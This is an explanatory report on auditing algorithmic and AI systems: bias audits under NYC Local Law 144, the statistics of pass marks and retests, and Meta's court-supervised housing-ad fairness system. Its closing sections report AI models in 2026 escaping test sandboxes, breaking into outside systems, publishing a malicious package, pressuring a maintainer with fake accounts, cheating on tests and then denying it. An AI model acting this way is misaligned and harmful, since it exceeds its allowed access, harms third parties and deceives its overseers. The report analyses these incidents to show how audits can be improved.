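New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, made these ratios part of AI auditing. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor examine the tools for bias every year and must publish a summary that includes the ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. The city set no minimum ratio. The law doesn't require employers to act on a disparity that an audit reveals, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city's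 rules also let the auditor decide how to interpret the evidence, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

Without an official pass mark, some people set their own. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards, even where nobody knew the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

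### What happened under Local Law 144

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits on the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants. Nobody can say how many of the other employers broke the law, because a missing audit may mean a violation, a tool outside the law or no tool. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the tool largely replaces human judgment or outweighs every other criterion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

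A city that adopted 0.8 as a pass mark would have to say whether one low ratio is enough to fail a tool, because many audits contain at least one. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. But Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all 116 audits they could find and report that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because a single report may contain about 30 ratios. If 4% of ratios were low, independently of each other, about 71% of such reports would contain at least one low ratio.

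Missing data could change many of the results. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, which is an extreme assumption. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

The published audits probably also overrepresent employers with good ratios. An employer with a bad ratio can decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, or pay for the audit and keep it off the website, since a published disparity might help someone sue. An official pass mark would have made the results easier to interpret, but it would also have given these employers another reason not to publish.

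Enforcement was too weak to counter this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached it.

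The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including written procedures, staff training, better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* argues that the law's scope is too narrow to change much of what employers do, a problem that better enforcement wouldn't fix.

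### False passes and false fails

Larkfield does have a limit, but a test can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the auditor holds 100 conversations with customers who fish for refunds, and the agent passes if it fails no more than once. One failure in 100 looks like exactly the 1% limit. For an agent with a true failure rate of *p*, the chance of passing is the chance of no failures plus the chance of one:

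(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ + 100*p*(1 − *p*)⁹⁹

An agent with a true rate of 2%, twice the limit, passes about 40% of the time (a false pass). An agent at exactly 1%, which is within the limit, fails about 26% of the time (a false fail). The table compares this rule with three others.

| Rule | Passes at a true rate of 0.2% | At 0.5% | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 conversations, at most 1 failure | 98% | 91% | 74% | 40% |
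| 100 conversations, no failures | 82% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 1,000 conversations, at most 10 failures | Over 99% | 99% | 58% | 1% |
| 1,000 conversations, at most 4 failures | 95% | 44% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

The second and fourth rules add a safety margin by requiring a result better than the limit. With 100 conversations, an agent with a true failure rate of 2% passes 13% of the time with the margin, compared with 40% without it. But the margin also fails 39% of agents whose true rate is 0.5%, half the limit. A larger sample works better. With 1,000 conversations and at most 10 failures allowed, an agent at 2% almost never passes and one at 0.5% almost always does. An agent very close to the limit still has about an even chance of passing under this rule, as it would with any sample size.

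The fourth rule suits serious harms. Four failures in 1,000 put the 95% upper confidence bound just under 1%, so the vendor has to show that its agent is within the limit, whereas under the third rule the auditor gives the agent the benefit of the doubt. An agent needs a true failure rate of about 0.2% to be fairly sure of passing under the fourth rule. That is reasonable for leaked addresses but perhaps excessive for muddled answers about returns.

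How much a buyer can infer from a pass also depends on the mix of agents that vendors submit. If one in five submitted agents has a true rate of 2% and the rest have a rate of 0.5%, about 10% of the agents that pass the first rule are over the limit. If half of the submitted agents are at 2%, that share rises to 31%.

### Why the retest rule matters as much

A quarterly auditor runs the test four times a year. Under the first rule, the agent at 2% has only about a 3% chance of passing all four rounds, so it will almost certainly lose a certificate within the year if a pass is required in every round. But it has about an 87% chance of passing at least one round, so with the same pass mark it will probably get a certificate if the vendor may advertise its best round.

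However, requiring four passes out of four can fail good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% fails at least one round in about 31% of years. An auditor could instead add up the last four rounds and allow at most 4 failures in 400 conversations. The agent at 0.5% would then pass 95% of the time and the one at 2% about 10% of the time. A running total reacts slowly when an agent suddenly gets worse, so the auditor should still investigate any unusually bad round, and start a new total when the vendor changes the model.

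Vendors will also ask for an immediate retest after a fail, often with the argument that the agent was unlucky. Sometimes it was. The following figures assume that the vendor has changed nothing in the meantime:

| After a failed round of 100 | Agent at 1% ends up passing | Agent at 2% ends up passing |
|---|---|---|
| No retest | 74% | 40% |
| One more round of 100, and a pass replaces the fail | 93% | 64% |
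| Up to two more such rounds | 98% | 79% |
| 900 more conversations, with at most 10 failures in all 1,000 | 84% | 41% |

Letting a pass erase an earlier fail helps the bad agent more than the borderline one. The last rule gives an unlucky vendor a fair second chance, because the first result still counts and the larger sample reduces the effect of luck. It is also expensive, which should discourage vendors from asking for it without good reason.

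After a genuine repair, the auditor should start counting again, because the old failures came from an earlier version of the agent. The vendor should first have to show what it changed. Otherwise, it could get a retest just by claiming a fix. The auditor can rerun the conversations that went wrong to check the repair, but only new conversations should count towards the pass mark.

### What the report should state

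Readers of the New York audits often lacked basic facts. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date of the tool's first use in 86% of the audits, though the law requires it, or the type of job in 62%. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had changed. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results.

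Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants reports to state their scope, limits and main findings clearly. She runs an audit firm and would benefit from stricter demands on auditors, but the advice is sound. The first page of a report on Larkfield's agent could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Website agent, settings of 1 March, with the model version and the $200 refund limit |
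| Dates | Tests from 10 to 21 March; report of 28 March |
| Scope | Conversations in English about orders, refunds and returns |
| Exclusions | Staff agent and data storage, which the vendor did not include in the contract |
| Method | 500 new hostile conversations for each fault; payment log checked; a person reviewed every flagged response |
| Leaked details | 2 of 500 (0.4%; upper bound 1.3%) |
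| Wrongful refunds | 15 of 500 (3%; upper bound 4.6%) |
| Wrong return terms | 40 of 500 (8%; upper bound 10.3%) |
| Pass mark for refunds | At most 1 failure in 500, to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is within 1% |
| Result | Fail, because of the refunds |
| Composite score | None, because the agent missed a critical floor; otherwise printed here beside the separate results, with its weights |
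| Disputed findings | The vendor considers 3 of the 15 refunds legitimate; the auditor disagrees and gives its reasons. Without them the rate would be 2.4%, still a fail |
| Repairs | Refunds by 15 April, return terms by 15 May; the auditor will test both |

The entry on disputed findings lets readers see whether a dispute could change the result. If the vendor's objection could turn a fail into a pass, a second auditor should grade the disputed conversations without knowing what either side said about them. If the public version has redactions, as Illinois permits, the report should mark each one and indicate whether the conclusion depends on the redacted material.

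People who quote only the result need rules too. MLCommons requires anyone who advertises an AILuminate grade to state the language, the benchmark's full name and version number, the system tested and the date on which they looked up the grade. Larkfield's "independently audited AI" badge from the earlier example would need at least the same details and a link to the report.

Old reports should stay online. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public repository run by the enforcing agency, with a permanent address for each audit and a machine-readable format. The repository could also list every audit when it begins. Otherwise a vendor can drop an audit that is going badly, hire another auditor and publish only the second audit. MLCommons does part of this by naming systems that qualified for its French results but whose providers had forbidden benchmarking or asked for the systems to be left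 out. In one edition these were models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA.

### After a fail

The first response to a failed audit should be to reduce harm to customers while the vendor works on a repair. At Larkfield, staff could handle every refund until the agent passes, while the agent continues to answer questions about deliveries. A fault such as leaked addresses justifies switching off account lookups on the day the auditor finds it, without waiting for the report. If the agent gives the wrong return terms, it may be enough to add a link to the official policy and give the vendor a few weeks to fix the error.

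The contract should specify these consequences in advance, because a vendor that has just failed will argue that its case is special. It should also name who can grant more time, and that person shouldn't work for the vendor. AIUC-1 requires deadlines for repairs, but a deadline has little effect unless missing it leads to a penalty, such as automatic suspension of the certificate. Buyers who relied on the certificate should hear about a suspension directly, since few will check a website every week.

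The vendor then looks for the cause, which may lie outside the model. If the agent grants refunds because the shop's written policy contradicts itself, a new model won't help. After confirming the repair with new conversations, the auditor should also repeat some tests that the agent passed before. An agent that has learned to refuse suspicious refunds may start refusing honest customers, and a refund test with only dishonest customers would miss this.

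Finally, the vendor should search the logs for real cases of the fault, because it may have existed since the last audit or longer, and the auditor should check a sample of that search. Larkfield bears the loss from wrongful refunds. But if the agent gave out customers' addresses, the shop has to find those customers and tell them, whether or not the agent passes its next test.

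## A worked case: Meta's housing advertisements

In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to change how it chooses which users see housing advertisements. An outside reviewer then checked the results every four months against public pass marks. Independent researchers later tested the same system with their own ads. Readers can therefore compare what the reviewer verified with what the system did for users and advertisers.

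### The lawsuit and the settlement

On 21 June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing, including in ads. The department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* calls the suit the department's first case against algorithmic bias under that act and sets out three allegations. The first is that Meta let advertisers select or exclude users by traits such as race and sex. The second is that Meta's Special Ad Audience tool could take such traits into account when it looked for users similar to people the advertiser already had in mind. The third is that Meta's own algorithms relied partly on such traits to decide which members of an advertiser's chosen audience saw the ad.

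The third practice is the hardest to correct. A landlord can target an ad at everyone in a city and still reach a mostly white audience, even if neither the landlord nor Meta intended it.

Meta settled the lawsuit on the day it was filed. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act, stopped using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and promised to build a new delivery system. The penalty was tiny for a company of Meta's size, but the department could have resumed the lawsuit if it found the new system inadequate. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets, and the court was to oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026.

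### How the system changes who sees an ad

Meta named its solution the Variance Reduction System. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. Each time Meta has room to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

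The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. This prediction can be one source of skew in who sees an ad. If Meta's model predicts that men click on an ad for a city apartment more often than women do, the ad will win more auctions to be shown to men.

The Variance Reduction System corrects for skew by changing the bid:

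1. The advertiser labels the ad as a housing ad. Meta also looks for unlabeled housing ads and refuses to run them without the label.
2. Once enough people have seen the ad, Meta measures how its impressions divide by sex and estimated race. An impression is one showing of an ad to one user.
3. Meta compares these shares with those of the eligible audience, the people the ad could have reached.
4. If a group is receiving too few impressions, a machine-learning model raises or lowers the bid for particular users to shift the balance. The model receives a numerical summary of each user, without the user's race or sex.
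5. Meta repeats the measurement throughout the campaign.

Advertisers don't see these adjustments or what they cost. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but doesn't record their race, so it estimates race from surnames and local census figures.

### The variance formula

The eligible audience consists of all users who fit the advertiser's criteria and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. A group's eligible share is its share of all the ad impressions that this audience received in those 30 days. Its delivered share is its share of the impressions of the ad in question. The variance, which differs from the variance in statistics textbooks, is half the sum of the gaps between the two:

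variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the ad's impressions and women receive 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

For race the formula uses four groups, as in this invented example:

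| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 58% | 8 points |
| Black | 20% | 14% | 6 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 17% | 3 points |
| Other | 10% | 11% | 1 point |

The gaps add up to 18 points, so the variance is 9%. That is within the settlement's looser limit of 10%, even though Black users received 30% fewer impressions than their eligible share. Under the four-fifths rule from employment law, the same figures would give a ratio of about 0.6, well below the required 0.8. An ad could be shown to no one in a group with a 10% eligible share and still be within the limit. The settlement's stricter 5% limit reduces this problem for the ads that meet it.

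### The targets and the results

The settlement doesn't require every ad to stay within the limits. It sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads in a four-month period whose variance is within a given limit. Meta had to meet lower targets at first and the final ones by the end of 2023. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) contains the first results, and two reports from 2024 contain later ones. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

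| Variance limit | First target | January to April 2023 | Final target | January to April 2024 | May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta also met four other targets, most of them slightly lower, which cover all ads with at least 300 impressions. It had to meet each target separately, so a good result for sex could not make up for a bad one for race. The race targets were harder to meet, and in early 2024 Meta exceeded the 81.0% target for race by only 1.9 points.

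Two parties negotiated these pass marks for one system, but other companies may adopt them. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor suggested in January 2023 that companies could treat the permitted variances as potential benchmarks, including for consumer credit ads.

### What Guidehouse checked

Meta proposed and pays the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Meta filed its compliance report for May to August 2024 on 30 September, and Guidehouse published its review, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a month later. The review confirmed that Meta had met all eight targets.

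Meta gave Guidehouse the number of impressions per group for each ad. Guidehouse used these totals to calculate each ad's variance, then the coverage, and compared its results with Meta's. The difference was 0.0 points on every target.

This perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations would contain the same mistake if Meta had miscounted impressions or put users in the wrong groups. An auditor who checked Larkfield's agent this way would add up the vendor's own list of failures without reading any conversations.

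Guidehouse partly compensated for this by using synthetic data. It invented users and ads, processed them with its own version of the method, and had Meta process the same data. Comparing the results tests whether Meta's software counts correctly, but not whether the real impression data Meta feeds into it is accurate.

While following up on the results of the synthetic tests, Meta found that some of its samples of eligible users were too small, and it replaced the faulty software in January 2024. In June 2024, Guidehouse reported that Meta had left some ads out of the calculation because their advertisers had labeled them as both housing and another category, such as employment. Guidehouse added them back, and Meta still met every target.

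The limits on Guidehouse's access are harder to excuse. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* that Meta would have to provide any information necessary to verify compliance, and that the court would settle disputes about this. Yet Guidehouse worked without records of individual users from the reporting period. According to Imana and colleagues, it also ran no test ads and received no information on costs.

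### Sampling, noise and race estimates

In its October 2024 report, Guidehouse made six observations, mostly about how Meta measures the two audiences. It concluded that none of them changed the result.

Meta estimates the eligible shares from a sample, normally of 6,000 users. Guidehouse found the selection consistent with random sampling and accepted samples as small as 4,500. It calculated the possible effect on coverage only where a sample had 385 users or fewer. That cutoff is generous, because a sample of 385 has a margin of error of 5 percentage points, as large as the stricter variance limit, compared with about 1.5 points for a sample of 4,500. However, very small samples were rare, and Guidehouse found that their largest possible effect was smaller than the amount by which Meta had exceeded its targets.

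Meta also adds random noise to its race figures, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. In 2023 Guidehouse had Meta process the same synthetic data 30 times with noise and compared the averages with its own noise-free results:

| | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Coverage at the 10% limit | 85.3% | 96.0% |
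| Coverage at the 5% limit | 32.9% | 54.2% |

The noise made Meta's results look worse, so it probably did not help Meta pass. Guidehouse identified two situations in which noise could raise coverage. One is when more ads lie just above a limit than just below it, which was not the case in the 2024 data. The other is when many ads have few impressions. Guidehouse accepted this possible effect because Meta handled low counts according to common practice.

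The noise can make the measurement for a single ad unreliable. One synthetic ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over the 30 runs, although its audience had not changed. A landlord could therefore learn little from one ad's race variance, even if Meta disclosed it.

The race estimates are even less certain. Meta assigns a user to a racial group if the estimated probability is above 50%. A higher threshold would make the assignments more accurate but leave more people unassigned. Guidehouse found that variance and coverage were sensitive to this choice and accepted 50% because researchers, companies and regulators commonly use it. Common use is a reasonable defense of the threshold, but it doesn't show how many people Meta puts in the wrong group.

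### Meeting the targets without widening access

A housing ad helps people only if they see it. Imana and colleagues describe three ways Meta could meet every target without more people seeing housing ads.

First, the formula counts impressions and ignores how many people received them. Suppose Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is zero. Counting reach, the number of different people who see an ad, would reveal the disparity.

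Second, every ad counts the same toward coverage, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. The race target at the 10% limit allows 19% of ads to exceed that limit. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes data, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could leave the largest ones uncorrected and still comply.

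There is no evidence that Meta did this, and the Justice Department said the system would operate on all housing ads. Guidehouse's figures are also weak evidence against it. From May to August 2024, coverage for race at the 10% limit was 85.5% for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and 83.8% for all ads with at least 300. But a campaign with 1,000 impressions is small. Guidehouse could settle the question by reporting coverage separately for the largest advertisers, as Imana and colleagues recommend.

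Third, Meta could reduce delivery to the favored group without increasing it for anyone else, which researchers call leveling down. If an ad goes from 600 impressions for men and 400 for women to 400 for each, the variance falls from 10% to zero, but women receive no more impressions than before.

The civil rights group Upturn turned these findings into a list of minimum standards. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system covers only sex and race, not traits such as disability and national origin. The system also treats sex and race separately, so an ad could reach enough women and enough Black users but very few Black women. Two of the researchers gave feedback on Upturn's explainer, so it isn't independent support for their findings.

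Ebadolahi also wants goals that don't depend on past ad delivery. The eligible shares do, because they count impressions from the previous 30 days. Suppose an eligible audience has as many women as men, but Meta showed the men 60 ads each in the past month and the women 40. The men's eligible share is then 60%, and a housing ad that goes 60% to men has a variance of zero. Some of that difference may reflect how much time people spend on the platform, but the target also preserves any part that Meta's algorithms caused.

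### The test with paired ads

To test the system in practice, Imana and colleagues bought ads as any customer could. They ran each ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. They advertised things other than housing, such as golf, a hair product, universities and insurance, because Meta could reject an unlabeled housing ad.

Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, so the researchers built audiences from North Carolina voter records, which include race, sex and address, and arranged them so that a viewer's location revealed the viewer's race. Each audience list had 30,000 people, divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each copy of an ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 impressions. Six ads, three audiences per ad, and separate tests for race and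 sex produced 36 pairs.

In all 18 pairs, the system reduced the variance by race from over 10% to under 10%, and in 15 of them to under 5%. The variance by sex needed less correction, since it was under 5% in 15 of the 18 ads (83%) even without the system, close to the final target of 84.5%. Six ads for other products can't represent the housing market, but the result raises the question of how many housing ads would have met the targets for sex without the system.

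The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of the ads that ran with the system on. This weakens these variance figures, because those ads were compared with their own average and were bound to come out close to it. The raw shares are more convincing. Black users received 60 to 65% of the hair product ad's impressions without the system and 43 to 44% with it.

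With the correction system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. These are largely the same finding, because reaching a tenth fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%.

Imana and colleagues looked for leveling down in the six pairs for the hair product. In four of them, both groups saw the ad less when the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain for the other. These results show that leveling down can happen, but not how common it is among housing ads, because they come from only six pairs of small campaigns for one product. The two copies of each ad also ran to different audiences, to keep them from bidding against each other, so some of the difference in cost may come from competing advertisers.

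The same hair product ad gave a worse result under the employment and credit labels, where Meta uses the system voluntarily. Between 55 and 60% of impressions went to Black users, much closer to the result without the system than to the result under the housing label. Meta has published no targets for those two categories, so the difference suggests that the binding housing targets had some effect. However, the test covered only one ad and three audiences, and a larger one would be cheap.

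### Splitting the budget

Paying more to reach people whom an algorithm used to pass over might be justified if it reduces discrimination. Imana and colleagues therefore tested whether a simpler method could avoid some of the extra cost. They ran four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined result with that of a single $20 campaign under Meta's system.

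In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the divided budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. The researchers compared it only with Meta's system, so dividing the budget may still cost more than ordinary delivery. They also caution that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups may cost more to reach.

Most landlords couldn't split their budgets this way themselves, because they don't know the race of their audience and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe protected traits. Meta could split the budget for them, using the race estimates it already makes. *Into the Unknown* (2026) discusses budget splitting as a way for advertisers to correct skew on platforms that Meta's system doesn't cover, such as Google Ads.

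### Meta's position

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, presents the system as progress, saying that approaches to algorithmic fairness are still evolving but that the company can't wait for consensus. He stresses the privacy protections and cites the reviewer's confirmation that Meta met the agreed standards. Meta went beyond the settlement by extending the system to US employment and credit ads in October 2023 and announcing its launch for housing and employment ads in Canada.

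Much of this is fair. Meta removed a tool that the department considered discriminatory, it met rising targets, and outsiders confirmed that its system reduces racial skew. The privacy protections are also a constraint, since an exact public count by race would require better information about each user's race. But privacy doesn't explain why the targets don't cover reach. Meta already reports each ad's reach to advertisers, and it could have given Guidehouse reach by group in the same aggregated form as impressions.

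### The end of court oversight

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither the Justice Department nor Meta appears to have announced what happened on that date. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, listed no filing after January 2023, so nobody had asked the court to end the oversight early or extend it by that update.

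The public reporting seems to have stopped much sooner. The Justice Department's web page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last updated in December 2024. A second department page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*, was last updated on 24 January 2025 and had not changed a year later. On the earlier schedule, three more reports should have appeared in that year. Meta promised in December 2023 to post the reports on its own site as they came out, but had added nothing to its page by July 2026. Guidehouse may have continued its reviews without anyone publishing them, but the public record covers less than two of the three and a half years for which the targets applied.

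Meta may well have kept the system. *Into the Unknown*, from May 2026, describes it as still operating. Meta's help page for special ad categories still covered housing in August, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies. But a label on an ad doesn't show what Meta does with the ad. The paired-ad test could show this without Meta's cooperation, and repeating all 36 pairs would cost $1,440 in advertising.

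## Whether passing an audit goes with less harm

Meta met its advertising targets without having to show that more people saw housing ads. Buyers of AI agents have a similar problem. Larkfield wants a pass to mean fewer leaked addresses and wrongful refunds over the coming year, but the auditor has measured only how the agent behaved in a test.

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later events such as incidents. A score with good construct validity can still predict them poorly if the agent changes or customers do things the testers never thought of.

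No published study appears to have compared AI safety ratings, benchmark grades or certificates with the incidents that followed. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than 100 experts, concluded that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, according to the website Live in the Future.

### Allowing for how systems are used

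Suppose a researcher counts a year's serious incidents at customer-service agents with and without a certificate. Each group handled 20 million conversations. The certified agents had 33 incidents and the others had 15, so the certificate looks worse than useless. But companies may be more likely to seek a certificate for agents that can move money, which have more opportunities to do harm. These invented figures split the totals by type of agent:

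| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Can move money | 32 incidents in 16 million conversations (2 per million) | 6 in 2 million (3 per million) |
| Only answers questions | 1 in 4 million (0.25 per million) | 9 in 18 million (0.5 per million) |
| All agents | 33 in 20 million (1.65 per million) | 15 in 20 million (0.75 per million) |

Within each type of agent, the certified ones had fewer incidents per conversation. The researcher therefore needs to know how much companies use each agent and what they let it do.

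The researcher also needs enough incidents. If certified agents have half the incident rate of comparable uncertified ones, and both groups handle the same number of conversations, a study needs about 70 incidents in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate is only a fifth lower, the study needs about 630. Both figures assume that incidents are independent, but twenty leaks from one badly configured agent would not be.

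### Few incidents and uneven reports

Public records are a poor source for such a study. According to the security firm RockCyber, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. But nobody knows how much the use of AI grew over the same period, and many incidents never reach the database. Severity is uncertain too. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker uses language models to classify the reports, and describes a pilot study to test whether they do this as consistently as experts.

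The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

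Companies with higher safety ratings had more confirmed incidents this year. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all confirmed that their models entered outside systems during tests, and in July 2026 they held the top four places among the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. If incidents were unrelated to rank, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. The most likely explanation is that these companies have more capable models, run more cybersecurity tests and disclose more of what they find.

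Companies can also choose which systems outsiders see. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time the institute was left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) adds that the decision caused concern inside the institute, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. If developers withhold their worst models, the audited ones will look safer than average even if auditing does nothing. The bias may be small if they withhold models for unrelated reasons, such as a tight release date.

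### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior

The closest thing to a study of predictive validity is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the older model's last reply and had the new model write one instead. An automated grader then checked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates of misbehavior. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

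OpenAI's usual safety tests consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among behaviors whose real rate changed by at least half, these tests correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. The replayed conversations did so 92% of the time. These percentages could come from as few as 13 comparisons (7 and 12 correct), so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

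A hard test can therefore be useful for finding faults even if it predicts poorly whether customers will encounter more of them. This matters for quarterly audits because they rely heavily on hostile conversations. Larkfield's auditor could also replay the ordinary messages sampled from the shop's logs to each new version of the agent, using a copy of the shop's systems so that no money moves.

For GPT-5.4, the replay method did no better overall than assuming that each misbehavior would be as common as it was with the previous model. It was more useful for behaviors that changed a lot, but it greatly underestimated how often the model would pass off a calculation as a web search, predicting 1.7 times per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

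The study also measured misbehavior rather than harm. The same kind of automated grader labeled both the predictions and the outcomes, so consistent grading mistakes would have made the two agree more than they should. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would behave better were correct 63.9% of the time. The estimated rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. These estimates could help an auditor decide what to examine first, but they are too rough to use for a pass mark.

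### What outsiders had tested before the break-ins

The break-ins of 2026 are a different kind of evidence, because several of the models had been through outside tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days later. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) cover the incidents at Meta and Google.

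Anthropic's four incidents all happened in exercises that one outside partner built. The model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

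Outsiders had examined some of these models for other risks. Claude Opus 4.7 was involved in one of the incidents, and UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of it for willingness to sabotage AI safety research. METR's review in May covered the risks of automated research. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it judged the alignment risk, meaning the risk from the model acting against its developer's intentions, to be low. The company has since acknowledged that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. No public outside assessment from before the incidents appears to have measured this behavior in the models from OpenAI, Google or Meta either.

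The transcripts from the partner's exercises showed what the models had done, but the exercises measured whether a model could get the data, and nobody checked at the time whether it had stayed within bounds. The January transcript went unnoticed until August. An auditor who scores only whether Larkfield's agent completes a task could likewise miss a privacy violation the agent commits along the way.

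UK AISI's own tests of Mythos 5 in July had a similar problem. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access to measure its hacking ability. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

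UK AISI's test of five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks came closer to measuring the right thing. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it. In one case, the institute had accidentally made a task impossible, and by its account the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. These results appeared on 22 July, too late to be a forecast, but they show that outsiders can measure this kind of behavior if they look for it.

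### Tests built after the event

Anthropic has since built tests that imitate the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Another measured how often models tried to leave their sandbox, the closed environment around a test, during ordinary coding work:

| Claude model | Runs with an escape attempt | Involved in one of the four incidents |
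|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | No |
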